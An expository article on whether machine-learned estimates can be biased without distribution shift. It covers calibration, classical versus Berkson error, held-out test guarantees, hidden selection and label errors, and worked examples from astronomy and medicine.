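# Distribution shift and in-distribution bias: can machine-learned estimates be biased when training, validation and test data share one distribution?

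## Predictions, data splits and the meanings of bias

Supervised machine learning fits a function to examples with known answers, then uses it to estimate unknown ones. Astronomers use it to estimate the ages of stars from their light, and economic historians use it to infer from names whether past taxpayers were men or women. Over the past decade, national statistical offices have begun to consider it for official statistics, according to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026). When such estimates are wrong, people usually suspect distribution shift, a difference between the processes that produced the training examples and the new cases. In-distribution bias is systematic error in an estimate built from predictions that is present even when the same process produced both sets of cases. Whether a set of predictions has it depends a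 good deal on the meaning of "unbiased", and the word has at least four meanings in this setting.

### Features, labels and splits

For each object, such as a star, a taxpayer or a village, the model takes features x and returns a prediction ŷ of a label y. For a star, x might be its spectrum (its brightness at many wavelengths) and y its age. The task is called regression if the label is a number and classification if it is a category.

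Training adjusts the function's internal parameters until its predictions on a set of labelled examples are close to the true labels. In regression, closeness is commonly measured by the squared error, (ŷ − y)², averaged over the examples. The function with the smallest possible average squared error returns, for each x, the average label of all objects with that x, written E[y | x]. So where a star's features leave its age uncertain, the best prediction is an average of the ages those features allow. Hogg and Villar (2024) note in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* that an estimated label draws on both the object's own features and the features and labels of the whole training set.

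A flexible model can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly and still fail on new data, so practitioners hold some labelled data back. They fit the model on a training set, compare versions and tune settings on a validation set, and measure the finished model's error on a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Under the right conditions, a good score on held-out data carries guarantees about further objects of the same kind. Most people use "test set" to mean the labelled data for this final check, but Hogg and Villar use it for the large unlabelled collection to which an astronomer applies the finished model.

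Here, a distribution p(x, y) specifies how often each combination of features x and label y occurs. Training, validation and test data have matched distributions when every object in all three sets is an independent draw from the same distribution. The easiest way to arrange this is to pool all the objects, shuffle them, and split them into the three sets. The sets will still differ by chance, but those differences shrink as the sets grow.

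*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as the failure of this condition, when the training distribution and the test distribution are not the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the three usual forms, according to which part of the recipe changes:

- Covariate shift: the features change in frequency, p(x), while the relation p(y | x) stays put.
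- Label shift: the labels change in frequency, p(y), while p(x | y) stays put.
- Concept shift: the relation between features and label, p(y | x), itself changes.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of covariate shift. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease, so there was little reason to expect it to work on real patients.

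*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) quantifies shift by giving each object a marker t that records whether it went into the training set. Total shift is the mutual information between t and the pair (x, y), which is how much information an object's features and label give about which set it is in. This total splits exactly into a covariate part and a concept part. Label shift has no separate term because a change in label frequencies shows up in the other two. If pure chance decides which objects go into training, the total is zero, and in-distribution bias, if it exists, has to occur under that condition.

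### One object or many

"How old is this star?" is a question about one object, whereas "Are stars near the centre of the Galaxy older on average than stars further out?" is a question about a population. Questions about counts, spreads and treatment effects are also population-level questions. The estimand is the exact population quantity that a study is meant to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), a methodological article in sociology, argues that researchers should first define the estimand precisely, without reference to any statistical model, and then work out which observable quantity bears on it and how to estimate that quantity. This advice matters when an analysis uses predictions, because researchers can easily compute the average of a model's outputs for the stars in a cluster and report it as the stars' average age, which is a different quantity.

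Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, show how much an estimate can change when predictions replace true values. They used a 1920 register of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers that records names, incomes and gender. Treating gender as unknown, they predicted it from the names with a simple classifier, which was right 81% of the time. With the true genders, the gap between women's and men's incomes was −0.822 log points, which puts women's typical income at about 44% of men's. With the predicted genders, it was −0.713, or about 49%. Nearly everyone the classifier labelled a woman was one (97.6%), but it labelled about a third of the women as men. Their lower incomes reduced the average for the group labelled men, which narrowed the estimated gap.

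The classifier had learned from a separate list of 2,000 Scandinavian names, not from the tax register, so some of the error may be ordinary distribution shift. This makes the case weaker evidence for bias without shift. It still shows that accuracy per person does not directly measure the accuracy of the estimated wage gap.

Questions about a population usually involve one more variable. Hogg and Villar's example is a star's guiding radius, roughly how far from the centre of the Galaxy it orbits. The astronomer knows this radius for every star and wants to plot age against it, but did not give it to the model as a feature. Such a quantity is a grouping variable, r.

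### Four meanings of "unbiased"

Suppose that stars come in only two ages, 4 and 10 billion years, equally common, and that the only feature is an instrument reading, which gives the correct age for 80% of stars and the wrong one for the other 20%. Training, validation and test stars are all drawn from this distribution.

Among stars with a reading of 10, four in five are truly 10 and one in five is truly 4, so their average age is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Among stars with a reading of 4 the average is 5.2. The best predictor therefore outputs 8.8 or 5.2, and every star falls into one of four kinds:

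| True age | Reading | Share of all stars | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 8.8 |

"Best" means having the smallest average squared error, which here is 5.76. Using the instrument's reading as the prediction gives 7.2, and predicting 7 for every star gives 9. The figures 8.8 and 5.2 are exact averages over the whole distribution, so the example involves no overfitting or shortage of training data.

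In the weakest sense of "unbiased", the average prediction equals the average true value, E[ŷ] = E[y]. Half the stars get predictions of 8.8 and half get 5.2, so the predictions average 7, the true mean. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, call this mean calibration and rank it lowest among their standards for medical risk models. It ranks lowest because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

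A user with a single prediction wants a stronger property, that predictions are right on average given the prediction, or E[y | ŷ] = ŷ. A model with this property is calibrated. The two-age predictor also has this property, since the stars predicted at 8.8 average 8.8 and those predicted at 5.2 average 5.2. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes that the conditional mean E[y | x] is always calibrated, and that predicting the overall mean for everyone is calibrated too. In the example, that would mean predicting 7 for every star, which is of no use for telling an old star from a young one.

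People confuse these two standards. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint-replacement surgery, sets out four nested levels of calibration and finds that several studies describe evidence for the lowest level in terms that fit a higher one. All four levels compare outcomes with predictions, either overall or among patients who share a predicted risk or a set of features, but none makes this comparison among patients who share the same true outcome.

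That question leads to a sense of "unbiased" that requires predictions to be right on average given the true label, E[ŷ | y] = y. The predictor fails this requirement. Of the stars truly aged 10 billion years, 80% get a prediction of 8.8 and 20% get 5.2, so their predictions average 8.08. Predictions for the stars truly aged 4 billion years average 5.92. The two averages differ by 2.16 billion years, while the true ages differ by 6 billion. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives the same behaviour for ordinary least-squares regression. The average prediction among objects with true label y is the overall mean plus R² × (y − mean), where R² is the share of the labels' variance that the predictions capture. With a mean of 7 and R² = 0.36, this gives 7 + 0.36 × 3 = 8.08 for the older stars, as in the example.

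Suppose the astronomer now studies a cluster made up only of stars aged 10, without telling the model which stars belong to it. Here, "unbiased" means right on average given the grouping variable, E[ŷ | r] = E[y | r]. If the instrument works as well inside the cluster as elsewhere, the cluster's predictions average 8.08 too. Averaging over a million cluster stars instead of a hundred makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. Unlike the other three senses, this one can't be assessed until the grouping is specified. If the stars are split by a coin toss, the predictions in both halves average 7, which is correct. In a region where three-quarters of the stars are old, the true mean is 8.5 but the predictions average 7.54.

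A cluster that contains only old stars has different label frequencies from the full data set, which is label shift in a sense. But no comparison of the training data with the new data would detect it, because cluster stars are equally common in both. The difference is between a subgroup and the whole, and subgroups are seldom worth studying unless they differ from the whole.

### Why no imperfect predictor passes every test

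Only a perfect predictor can be right on average both given its prediction and given the true label. The first condition, calibration, implies that Cov(y, ŷ) = Var(ŷ), and the second implies that Cov(y, ŷ) = Var(y). The variance of the error y − ŷ is Var(y) + Var(ŷ) − 2Cov(y, ŷ), which is zero when both conditions hold.

Statisticians who work on measurement error have long called the two sides of this choice classical error and Berkson error. *Generalized measurement error* (Kroc, 2023) treats them as two different calibrating conditions. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026) defines error as classical when the measurements of any given true value average to that value, as with a thermometer whose readings are noisy but not consistently high or low. Error is Berkson when the true values behind any given measurement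 average to that measurement, as when a factory's records give every worker in a group the group's average exposure. The best predictions in the two-age example have Berkson error.

One can instead build a predictor with classical error for the same stars. It has to output 12 when the reading is 10, and 2 when the reading is 4. Its outputs for stars truly aged 10 then average 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, so the cluster's average age is exactly right. But no star is 12 or 2 billion years old, and the average squared error rises from 5.76 to 16. Training a model to minimise squared error will therefore not produce this predictor, which is also a worse choice for estimating the age of a single star.

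Epidemiologists often regard Berkson error as the milder kind, which is reasonable when the mismeasured quantity is the explanatory variable, such as a worker's exposure to dust. In that case, as Cooper and colleagues explain, the error makes a linear regression less precise but does not change the size of the estimated effect. In the cluster study, the predicted age is the outcome, and the same kind of error produced 8.08 instead of 10.

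The two kinds of error also distort the spread of a population in opposite directions. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that true values vary more than assigned ones under Berkson error and less under classical error. In the example, the true ages lie 3 billion years either side of the mean, so their variance is 9. The best predictions lie 1.8 billion years either side, so their variance is 3.24. The difference of 5.76 equals their mean squared error. By contrast, the predictor that outputs 12 and 2 has a variance of 25. An astronomer who estimated the standard deviation of stellar ages from the best predictions would report 1.8 billion years instead of 3 billion.

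## The case that matched distributions make estimates trustworthy

A defender of standard practice can accept all of this arithmetic and still trust a good held-out score. The defender argues that a model that predicts well on a random sample of the cases it will be used on will also predict well on the rest, and this is a theorem. The defender also claims that if an estimate built from the model's predictions later proves wrong, the later cases must have differed from the sample, whether or not anyone noticed. This second claim is an assumption about the cause of the error, though it has often been right.

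### What a held-out score guarantees

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, for example 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one. The risk is the average loss over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the test error, which is the average loss over a set of test objects, can estimate it. Suppose the test objects are independent draws from the distribution that the model will face in use, and nobody used them to build the model. Then each object's loss has an expected value equal to the risk, and so does the average of these losses, which makes the test error an unbiased estimate of the error in use. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from a French computer science laboratory, explains that this guarantee no longer holds if the test sample depends on the training sample.

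Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance can push the test error away from R. For losses between 0 and 1,

P(|test error − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof starts from Hoeffding's lemma, which lecture slides from Université Paris-Saclay state for any bounded variable. For a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and any number λ, the lemma gives log E[exp(λ(ℓ − R))] ≤ λ²/8. Because the n losses are independent, these logarithms add up, and the chance that the test error exceeds R by at least ε is at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). Doubling the bound covers errors in the other direction.

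With 2,048 test objects, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 4096), or about 0.03. If a classifier gets 12% of those objects wrong, its true error rate lies between 9% and 15% with at least 95% confidence. The margin is the same for a straight-line fit and for a neural network with billions of parameters, whatever the shape of the distribution.

*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains why training data alone cannot show how well a model generalises. The bound applies to a function fixed in advance, whereas training picks a function because its losses on the training objects are small. Choosing among finished models on a validation set weakens the bound less. To cover k models at once, the margin grows to √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n), which is 0.045 for 100 models and 2,048 objects. A public test set can become less reliable more slowly, because researchers may overfit to it over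 time, which Hardt lists among the criticisms of benchmarks.

### Averages that the ideal predictor gets right

The ideal squared-error predictor, f(x) = E[y | x], also gets many averages exactly right. At every x its errors y − f(x) average zero by definition, so they still average zero after weighting by any function g of the features:

E[(y − f(x)) g(x)] = 0.

Setting g(x) = 1 everywhere shows that the average prediction equals the average label. Setting g(x) = 1 where the prediction equals some value v, and 0 elsewhere, shows that objects predicted at v have an average label of v, so f is calibrated. The same argument works for any group defined by the features. If colour were a feature, for example, an astronomer with the ideal predictor could compare the mean ages of red and blue stars from predictions alone.

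This suggests a remedy for the star cluster in the two-age example, where the predictions averaged 8.08 billion years instead of 10. The astronomer could add cluster membership to the features, and the ideal predictor would then output 10 for every member, whatever the instrument reading. Even ordinary least-squares regression would get the cluster's average right. It makes the errors average zero when weighted by any feature in the regression, so a feature equal to 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside forces the cluster's average error to zero, however poor the individual predictions are. But the training data must then include labelled cluster stars, and the estimates for new members depend more on those labels than on the new stars' light.

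### Failures that follow from shift

A model that passed its held-out test can be much less accurate when the cases change. Jaques's university lecture *Prediction Pitfalls* cites a 2021 benchmark in which a classifier trained on medical images from three hospitals was right on 93.2% of held-out images from those hospitals and 70.3% of images from a fourth.

Recent medical studies report falls of the same kind. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a diabetes model on a large US health survey that was not used in its training. The model's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with diabetes above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The share of the model's positive calls that were correct fell from 43.8% to 22.3%. The paper attributes this second fall to the survey's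 lower rate of diabetes (13.3% against 18.5%), different feature distributions, and self-reported labels instead of laboratory tests. All three forms of shift were therefore present. The 43.8% looks too high, since the reported sensitivity (76.2%), specificity (69.5%) and diabetes rate imply about 36%, but a fall from 36% to 22.3% would still be large.

A model can even do worse than chance on data unlike its training data. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, two simple classifiers of heart-sound recordings had AUCs of 0.670 and 0.690 on data like their training data. On one outside data set, their AUCs were 0.305 and 0.324, so they ranked patients in the wrong order more often than not.

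Some shifts do little harm. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tests AI agents that build medical prediction models, and scores the models with and without a change of population. When the models moved between two breast-cancer data sets, those built by one kind of agent kept 85–86% of their score and those built by another kept 97–99%. On intensive-care data from new hospitals, scores hardly changed. The effect of a shift depends on whether it changes anything the model relies on, and a held-out score from the original population can't show whether it does.

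Other work links the damage to the degree of mismatch, which is consistent with this view. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) used six groups of surgical patients and found that a model's calibration on a new group depended strongly on how similar that group was to the one used to develop the model. A good result at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that the hospital had similar patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores a model separately on outside patients who resemble those in the development data and on those who don't, so that a user can see whether a poor overall result comes from the model or from the mix of patients.

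### Splits that match each other but not the population

In all of these cases, a second data set exposed the problem. When all the data come from one source, a shift can go unseen, because the training, validation and test sets can match one another perfectly while none of them matches the population in question. Defenders of the view can therefore best answer reports of in-distribution bias by arguing that the bias may come from an unseen shift.

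*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) formally distinguishes the target population Q, such as everyone in the United States, from the population P that made it into the data, such as one hospital's patients. P is Q restricted to people with S = 1, where S records selection. However carefully researchers shuffle and split a sample from P, the held-out guarantee applies only to the risk under P. The paper's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which its developers trained on data from three healthcare systems before its use spread across the country. According to an article that Jaques quotes, the model missed sepsis 67% of the time.

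If researchers know which variables drive selection and can observe them in both P and Q, they can correct the estimate by reweighting. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients have high incomes and 20% have low incomes, while the population is split evenly, and the model's average loss is 0.1 for high-income patients and 0.3 for low-income patients. The held-out loss is 0.14. Weighting each patient by the ratio of population share to sample share (0.625 for high incomes and 2.5 for low) gives 0.2, which is the population figure if income alone drives selection. Liu and colleagues address the harder case where population data are missing for some of the selection variables. They multiply each weighted loss by the largest factor by which any value of the missing variables could raise the probability of that patient's features and label. The result is an upper limit on the population risk, provided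 that selection depends on features and labels only through the selection variables and that the sample includes every kind of person in the population.

Data collectors sometimes publish the weights, and modellers ignore them. The US health survey NHANES recruits extra older adults and members of minority groups, and supplies weights that restore the national proportions. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models on NHANES to predict diabetes, one with the weights and one without. Both had an AUC of 0.782 on unweighted test data. On weighted test data, the unweighted model scored 0.809 and the weighted model 0.830, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between the models may be chance. More importantly, the unweighted model scored differently on the sample and the population, and in this case higher on the population. Oh and colleagues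 explain that weighted and unweighted scores target different estimands.

Random splitting can also break independence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but put images of the same patient in both the training and the test set. They also describe autism research that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so tested its models on an easier population than the one it made claims about. They class both as leakage, a flaw in data handling that usually inflates a model's score. Their survey found some form of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Because leakage is so common, it is reasonable to look for a hidden mismatch before accepting that a model is biased on matched data.

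### A star catalogue and its missing stars

J-PLUS, a survey that photographs the sky through 12 colour filters, is a clear example of hidden selection and how to correct it. Hernán-Caballero, Vázquez Ramió and colleagues (2026), in *J-PLUS*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a source of light is a star in our Galaxy rather than a galaxy or a quasar (the very bright core of a distant galaxy). The labels came from spectra that other surveys had taken of about 4.15 million sources. The team randomly assigned 96% of these sources to training and 2% each to validation and testing. The probabilities were well calibrated on the test set of about 83,000 sources: among those given a 30% chance of being a star, about 30% were stars.

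The same probabilities were too low for the full catalogue of 79 million sources. The surveys that supplied the spectra had selected against stars, especially faint ones, so stars were too rare in all three splits. By Bayes' rule, any calibrated prediction depends on how common each class is. The odds that a source is a star equal the ratio of stars to other sources, multiplied by how many times more likely its colours are for a star than for anything else. A network trained on the labelled sources learns that ratio from them.

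The correction therefore divides out the training odds and multiplies in the survey's:

p_cal / (1 − p_cal) = p_raw / (1 − p_raw) × [π_full / (1 − π_full)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)],

where p_raw is the network's output, p_cal is the corrected probability, and π_train and π_full are the shares of stars in the training data and in the whole survey. Suppose stars make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the survey. The correction multiplies the odds by 9, so a raw probability of 0.3 becomes 0.79, while a raw probability of 0.999 hardly moves.

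Nobody knows π_full in advance, so the team estimated it from the unlabelled sources with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, separately in narrow bands of brightness. The algorithm starts with a guess of 0.5, uses it to correct every source's probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next guess, and repeats until the guess changes by less than one part in a million. The correction had a negligible effect for sources brighter than about magnitude 19, because the network's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. It significantly raised the estimated share of stars among sources fainter than magnitude 20, where the colours are noisier and the network's output depends more on the training frequencies.

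This procedure assumes pure label shift, meaning that stars of a given brightness have the same mix of colours in the training data as in the survey. Surveys that choose their targets by colour could violate this assumption. Hernán-Caballero and colleagues therefore checked the result without using labels. Galaxies and quasars should be about equally common in every direction, while stars are more common towards the plane of the Milky Way. The corrected counts followed this pattern except close to the plane, where misclassifying about 3.5% of the stars would account for the excess of apparent galaxies. This is close to an ideal case for the view that shift is to blame. The training, validation and test data matched, but the estimate was wrong because class frequencies differed in the survey, and replacing those frequencies largely fixed it.

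### Wrong labels in every split

Reweighting doesn't help when the labels are wrong in the same way throughout. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raised this problem in reply to a 2021 study of chest X-rays. That study found that models wrongly reported "no finding", meaning no disease, more often for historically underserved groups, and concluded that the models underdiagnosed them. But the training and test labels came from a random split of the same records. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, both sets would contain the same kind of mistake.

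Suppose that in each of two groups 100 patients have a disease that is visible on the X-ray. Doctors recorded all 100 cases in the first group but wrote "no finding" for 30 patients in the second. A model that detects the disease in all 200 patients disagrees with 30 test labels, all in the second group, and these count as errors. A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' omissions gets a perfect score in both groups, so it wrongly appears to be the fairer model. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, because it concerns agreement with the recorded labels. More test data from the same records would make the scores more precise but would not correct the conclusion about fairness.

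Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish this annotation shift from differences between groups in age or in how common disease is, which can also produce unequal error rates. Among women over 40 in one of the data sets, 7% to 9% had the label "no finding", depending on ethnic group, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. Researchers can correct for such differences by resampling, reweighting or moving the decision threshold, but the main remedy for wrong labels is relabeling the data. The argument shows that a random split couldn't have settled whether the models in the 2021 study were fair. It doesn't show that they were, and Bernhardt and colleagues don't claim that it does.

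### Removing the shift from a gravitational-lens study

Reports of in-distribution bias are hard to confirm with real records, because a hidden shift or a shared label error is always possible. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the distribution and knows every true value. Venkatraman, Erickson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on simulated gravitational lenses in *Lens Model Accuracy in the Expected LSST Lensed AGN Sample*. In a gravitational lens, the mass of a foreground galaxy bends the light of an object behind it into arcs or multiple images. Astronomers can use lenses to measure how fast the universe expands, but they need to know how the foreground galaxy's mass is arranged.

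The team trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated images. For each image it outputs a Gaussian distribution over the lens's properties, and the centre of that Gaussian serves as the prediction. Two properties mattered most: the Einstein radius, which sets the angular size of the lens, and the density slope, which describes how steeply the galaxy's mass thins out from its centre. The main test set had 1,344 simulated lenses with realistic properties, which differed from the broad training distribution in several ways. The team then tested the same network on lenses drawn from the training distribution itself. They did all this with complete images, and again with a network trained and tested on images without the foreground galaxy's light. The average errors (prediction minus truth) were as follows:

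| Test set | Images | Einstein radius (arcseconds) | Density slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Complete | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Matched | Complete | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Shifted | Foreground light removed | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Matched | Foreground light removed | −0.00 | +0.01 |

Distribution shift accounts for most of the error in the slope. On complete images, the bias fell from about 3% to about 1% when the distributions matched. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect the cause is the size of the galaxies behind the lenses, which were mostly larger in the training images than in the realistic test set. A small galaxy seen through an ordinary lens can look much like a large one seen through a lens with a steeper slope, so a network trained on large galaxies would overestimate the slope.

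But some bias remained in both properties on complete images, and neither hidden selection nor wrong labels can explain it. The network's uncertainty estimates didn't reveal this bias, since they agreed perfectly with the actual errors on the matched set. An average error of 0.01 is hard to detect when the typical uncertainty is 0.16. The team attributes the bias to a Gaussian being too rigid for the true range of possibilities, or to the network not being flexible enough, and recommends more flexible distributions.

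The Gaussian shape can't fully explain the residual, though. The network learned by maximising the probability that its Gaussians gave to the true values. For any one image, the best Gaussian by that standard is centred on the true conditional mean, E[y | x], even if the real distribution is lopsided. A network that reached this optimum would have an average error of zero on matched data, so the residual suggests that this network stopped short of it. The residual is weak evidence against the view, because a defender of matched data can attribute it to imperfect training, and because it is small and the published tables give it to two decimal places without a standard error.

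The uncertainties in the same experiment point to a larger problem. True slopes in the training distribution have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the network's predictions from images still had an uncertainty of about 0.16. If those uncertainties are right, the predictions capture roughly 1 − 0.16²/0.2² = 36% of the variance in the slopes, the same share as in the two-age example. By Lee and Chen's formula, lenses with a true slope of 2.2 would then get an average prediction of about 2.07. That error of 0.13 is thirteen times the residual of 0.01. The table can't show this because predictions that are too low for steep lenses cancel those that are too high for shallow lenses in the overall average. Venkatraman and colleagues combined their predictions into estimates for a whole population of lenses only for the shifted test set, because their method assumes that the test distribution is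 narrower than the training distribution.

### Average loss and the averages of groups

The held-out guarantee applies to the average loss over the distribution the test set was drawn from. In the two-age example, each squared error is either 1.44 or 23.04. With 2,048 test stars, Hoeffding's inequality therefore puts the measured average within about 0.65 of the true average of 5.76, with at least 95% confidence. The test would work as intended, but the estimated age of the old cluster would still be 1.92 billion years too low.

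A low average loss puts some limit on the error in a group's mean. If a group makes up a share s of the population, its average error can't exceed √(mean squared error / s). This limit is 2.4 billion years for the whole population of stars, but 24 billion years for a cluster with 1% of them, which is useless when the only possible ages are 4 and 10 billion years.

Researchers can instead measure the average error inside the group, provided that the test set records the grouping variable. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but the sample is now only the test objects in that group. A cluster with 1% of the stars would contribute about 20 of the 2,048 test stars, giving a margin of about 2.9 billion years either way, which is too wide to reveal an error of 1.92 billion years. Such checks are easy to neglect even when groups are large. In *Auto-MD-bench*, the AI agents broke down performance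 by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments.

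## The case that averaging predictions produces bias without any shift

An average of many predictions is usually more reliable than any single one because random errors go in both directions and largely cancel. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go the same way, however many predictions are included. The astrophysicist Hogg and the applied mathematician Villar argue from this that a model can predict well, without any distribution shift, and still lead to badly wrong answers to questions about a population.

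Suppose each star's predicted age has a random error of typical size 1 and a fixed error of 0.1. The fixed error would be too small to notice in a single star. Averaging 10,000 stars cuts the typical random error, called the standard error, to 0.01 but leaves the fixed error at 0.1, so the average is ten standard errors from the truth. With a million stars, it is a hundred standard errors away.

A regression reaches its lowest average error per object by accepting some bias in exchange for less scatter, so Hogg and Villar don't treat the fixed error as a fault in the model. The tradeoff is sensible for anyone who wants the age of one star, but it causes problems when astronomers publish a catalogue of predicted labels and other people average them. Hogg and Villar see this misuse repeatedly in astrophysics and admit they produced some of the catalogues themselves.

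### A simulation with matched data

They demonstrated the problem on invented stars, for which they knew the true relation between age and guiding radius and could make the training and test data match exactly. They generated each star in five steps:

1. Draw a guiding radius r between 0 and 14.
2. Draw a true age from a Gaussian with mean 14 − r and variance 4, so that stars near the centre tend to be older. Discard the star if its age falls outside the range 0 to 14.
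3. Draw 14 nuisance numbers, which play the part of everything else that affects a star's light.
4. Combine the age and the nuisance numbers into 110 pixel values, clip these to the range 0 to 1, and add a little noise. The result looks roughly like a stellar spectrum and serves as the features x.
5. Add noise of variance 1 to the true age. This "measured age" is the label y.

The radius is not among the features, so the spectrum is the model's only source of information about it. The spectrum gives only weak information about age. With Hogg and Villar's settings, before clipping, differences in age change a typical pixel about a tenth as much as the nuisance numbers do.

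They trained a small neural network, with three layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, on 4,096 of these stars and validated it on another 2,048. They then used it to predict the ages of 100,000 more, without ever giving it their labels. All three sets came from the same process.

In validation, the predicted and measured ages followed a line with a slope of one and an intercept of zero, with plenty of scatter but no sign of strong bias. Hogg and Villar then sorted the 100,000 stars into bins by radius and plotted the mean predicted age in each bin. At both ends of the radius range, these means differed from the true means by about 30 standard errors. The 4,096 training labels, binned the same way, gave noisier means that agreed with the true ones.

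They therefore advise an investigator who wants to know how age varies with radius to "just use the training set". The other 100,000 stars made the answer worse, even though they came from the same distribution and outnumbered the training stars 24 to 1.

The figure of 30 standard errors depends on both the number of test stars and the size of the error. With a million test stars, the same network would have been wrong by about 95 standard errors, even if its predictions were no worse. The figure shows that the discrepancy isn't chance, but whether it matters for astronomy depends on its size in years.

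Hogg and Villar raise two objections to their own example. The first is that the features contain little information about the label. They agree, and add that the bias shrinks as the features become more informative, but note that weak features are normal in stellar spectroscopy, where a star's age affects its light only subtly. The second is that the result may depend on the network's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. They reply that their data are simple enough for the network to model, so capacity isn't the main problem. But they concede that capacity affects the details, that simpler models are sometimes less biased, and that they didn't test this fully.

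### Why the ideal predictor has the same problem

One way to test whether the network's limited capacity causes the bias is to replace the network with the best possible predictor, f(x) = E[y | x], and see whether the bias disappears.

The average true age at radius r is E[y | r]. To compute it in two steps, first average the ages of stars that share both x and r, then average the results over the values of x that occur at that radius. The mean prediction at radius r involves the same second step. But its first step averages over all stars with features x, wherever they orbit. The difference between the two is

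E[ŷ | r] − E[y | r] = E[ E[y | x] − E[y | x, r] | r ].

This is zero if E[y | x, r] = E[y | x], meaning that r adds no information about the average y beyond what x provides. If r does add information, the two averages are equal only where the differences happen to cancel.

The equation describes a single distribution and a predictor that already has the smallest possible squared error, so greater capacity can't remove the bias. It includes no training set, sample size or network, whereas Hogg and Villar's network had finite training data and may have had further errors. Their plot doesn't separate those errors from the bias in the equation.

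Knowing r adds nothing when the features already determine r, as in the earlier comparison of red and blue stars. Guiding radius does add information, because a star's spectrum gives only a rough idea of its age and the radius narrows it down.

### The trend in exact numbers

A simplified version of the invented stars allows an exact calculation. In this version, r is uniform between 0 and 14, and age has mean 14 − r and variance 4 as before. Stars whose ages fall outside the range are now kept. A single reading x, equal to the age plus Gaussian noise of variance 2, replaces the spectrum, and the label is the true age.

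The mean age of all stars is 7. Differences in radius contribute 14²/12 = 16.33 to the variance of age and individual scatter contributes 4, making 20.33. The readings have a variance of 22.33. The best straight-line prediction is then

ŷ = 7 + λ(x − 7), with λ = 20.33/22.33 ≈ 0.91.

The pull towards the training average is called shrinkage, and the shrinkage factor λ is the fraction of a true difference that remains in the predictions. The noise averages out at every radius, so the mean reading at r is 14 − r and the mean prediction is 7 + 0.91 × (7 − r). At r = 0.5 the true mean age is 13.5 and the mean prediction is 12.92, which is 0.58 too low. At r = 13.5 the mean prediction is 0.58 too high, and at r = 7 it is correct.

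Sorting 100,000 such stars into 14 equal bins puts about 7,143 in each. The predictions in a bin have a standard deviation of 2.23, so their mean has a standard error of 2.23/√7143 ≈ 0.026. The error of 0.58 is 22 times as large. The simplified stars reproduce most of the effect that Hogg and Villar found, and the effect is about 4% of the mean age in the innermost bin.

The case for using the training set alone is fairly strong here. With 4,096 labelled stars, each bin has about 293, and its mean age has a standard error of 0.12, a fifth of the bias in the outermost bins. The advantage is larger for the overall trend, where the training labels give a slope of −1 with a standard error of 0.008 and the predictions give −0.91. But in the two bins on either side of r = 7, the predictions are off by only 0.04 and give a more accurate mean than the labels do.

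The stars with a reading of 13.5 show where the 0.58 comes from. Some orbit close to the centre and really are about that old. Others are younger stars that orbit further out, and noise has raised their readings. At r = 4, for example, stars with this reading have an average age of 12.3. Across the whole population, stars with a reading of 13.5 average about 12.9, so 12.9 is the right prediction for a star if only its reading is known. At r = 0.5, however, stars with this reading average 13.5. An analyst who averages the predictions at that radius underestimates the age of these stars, because the predictions allow for the possibility that they orbit further out.

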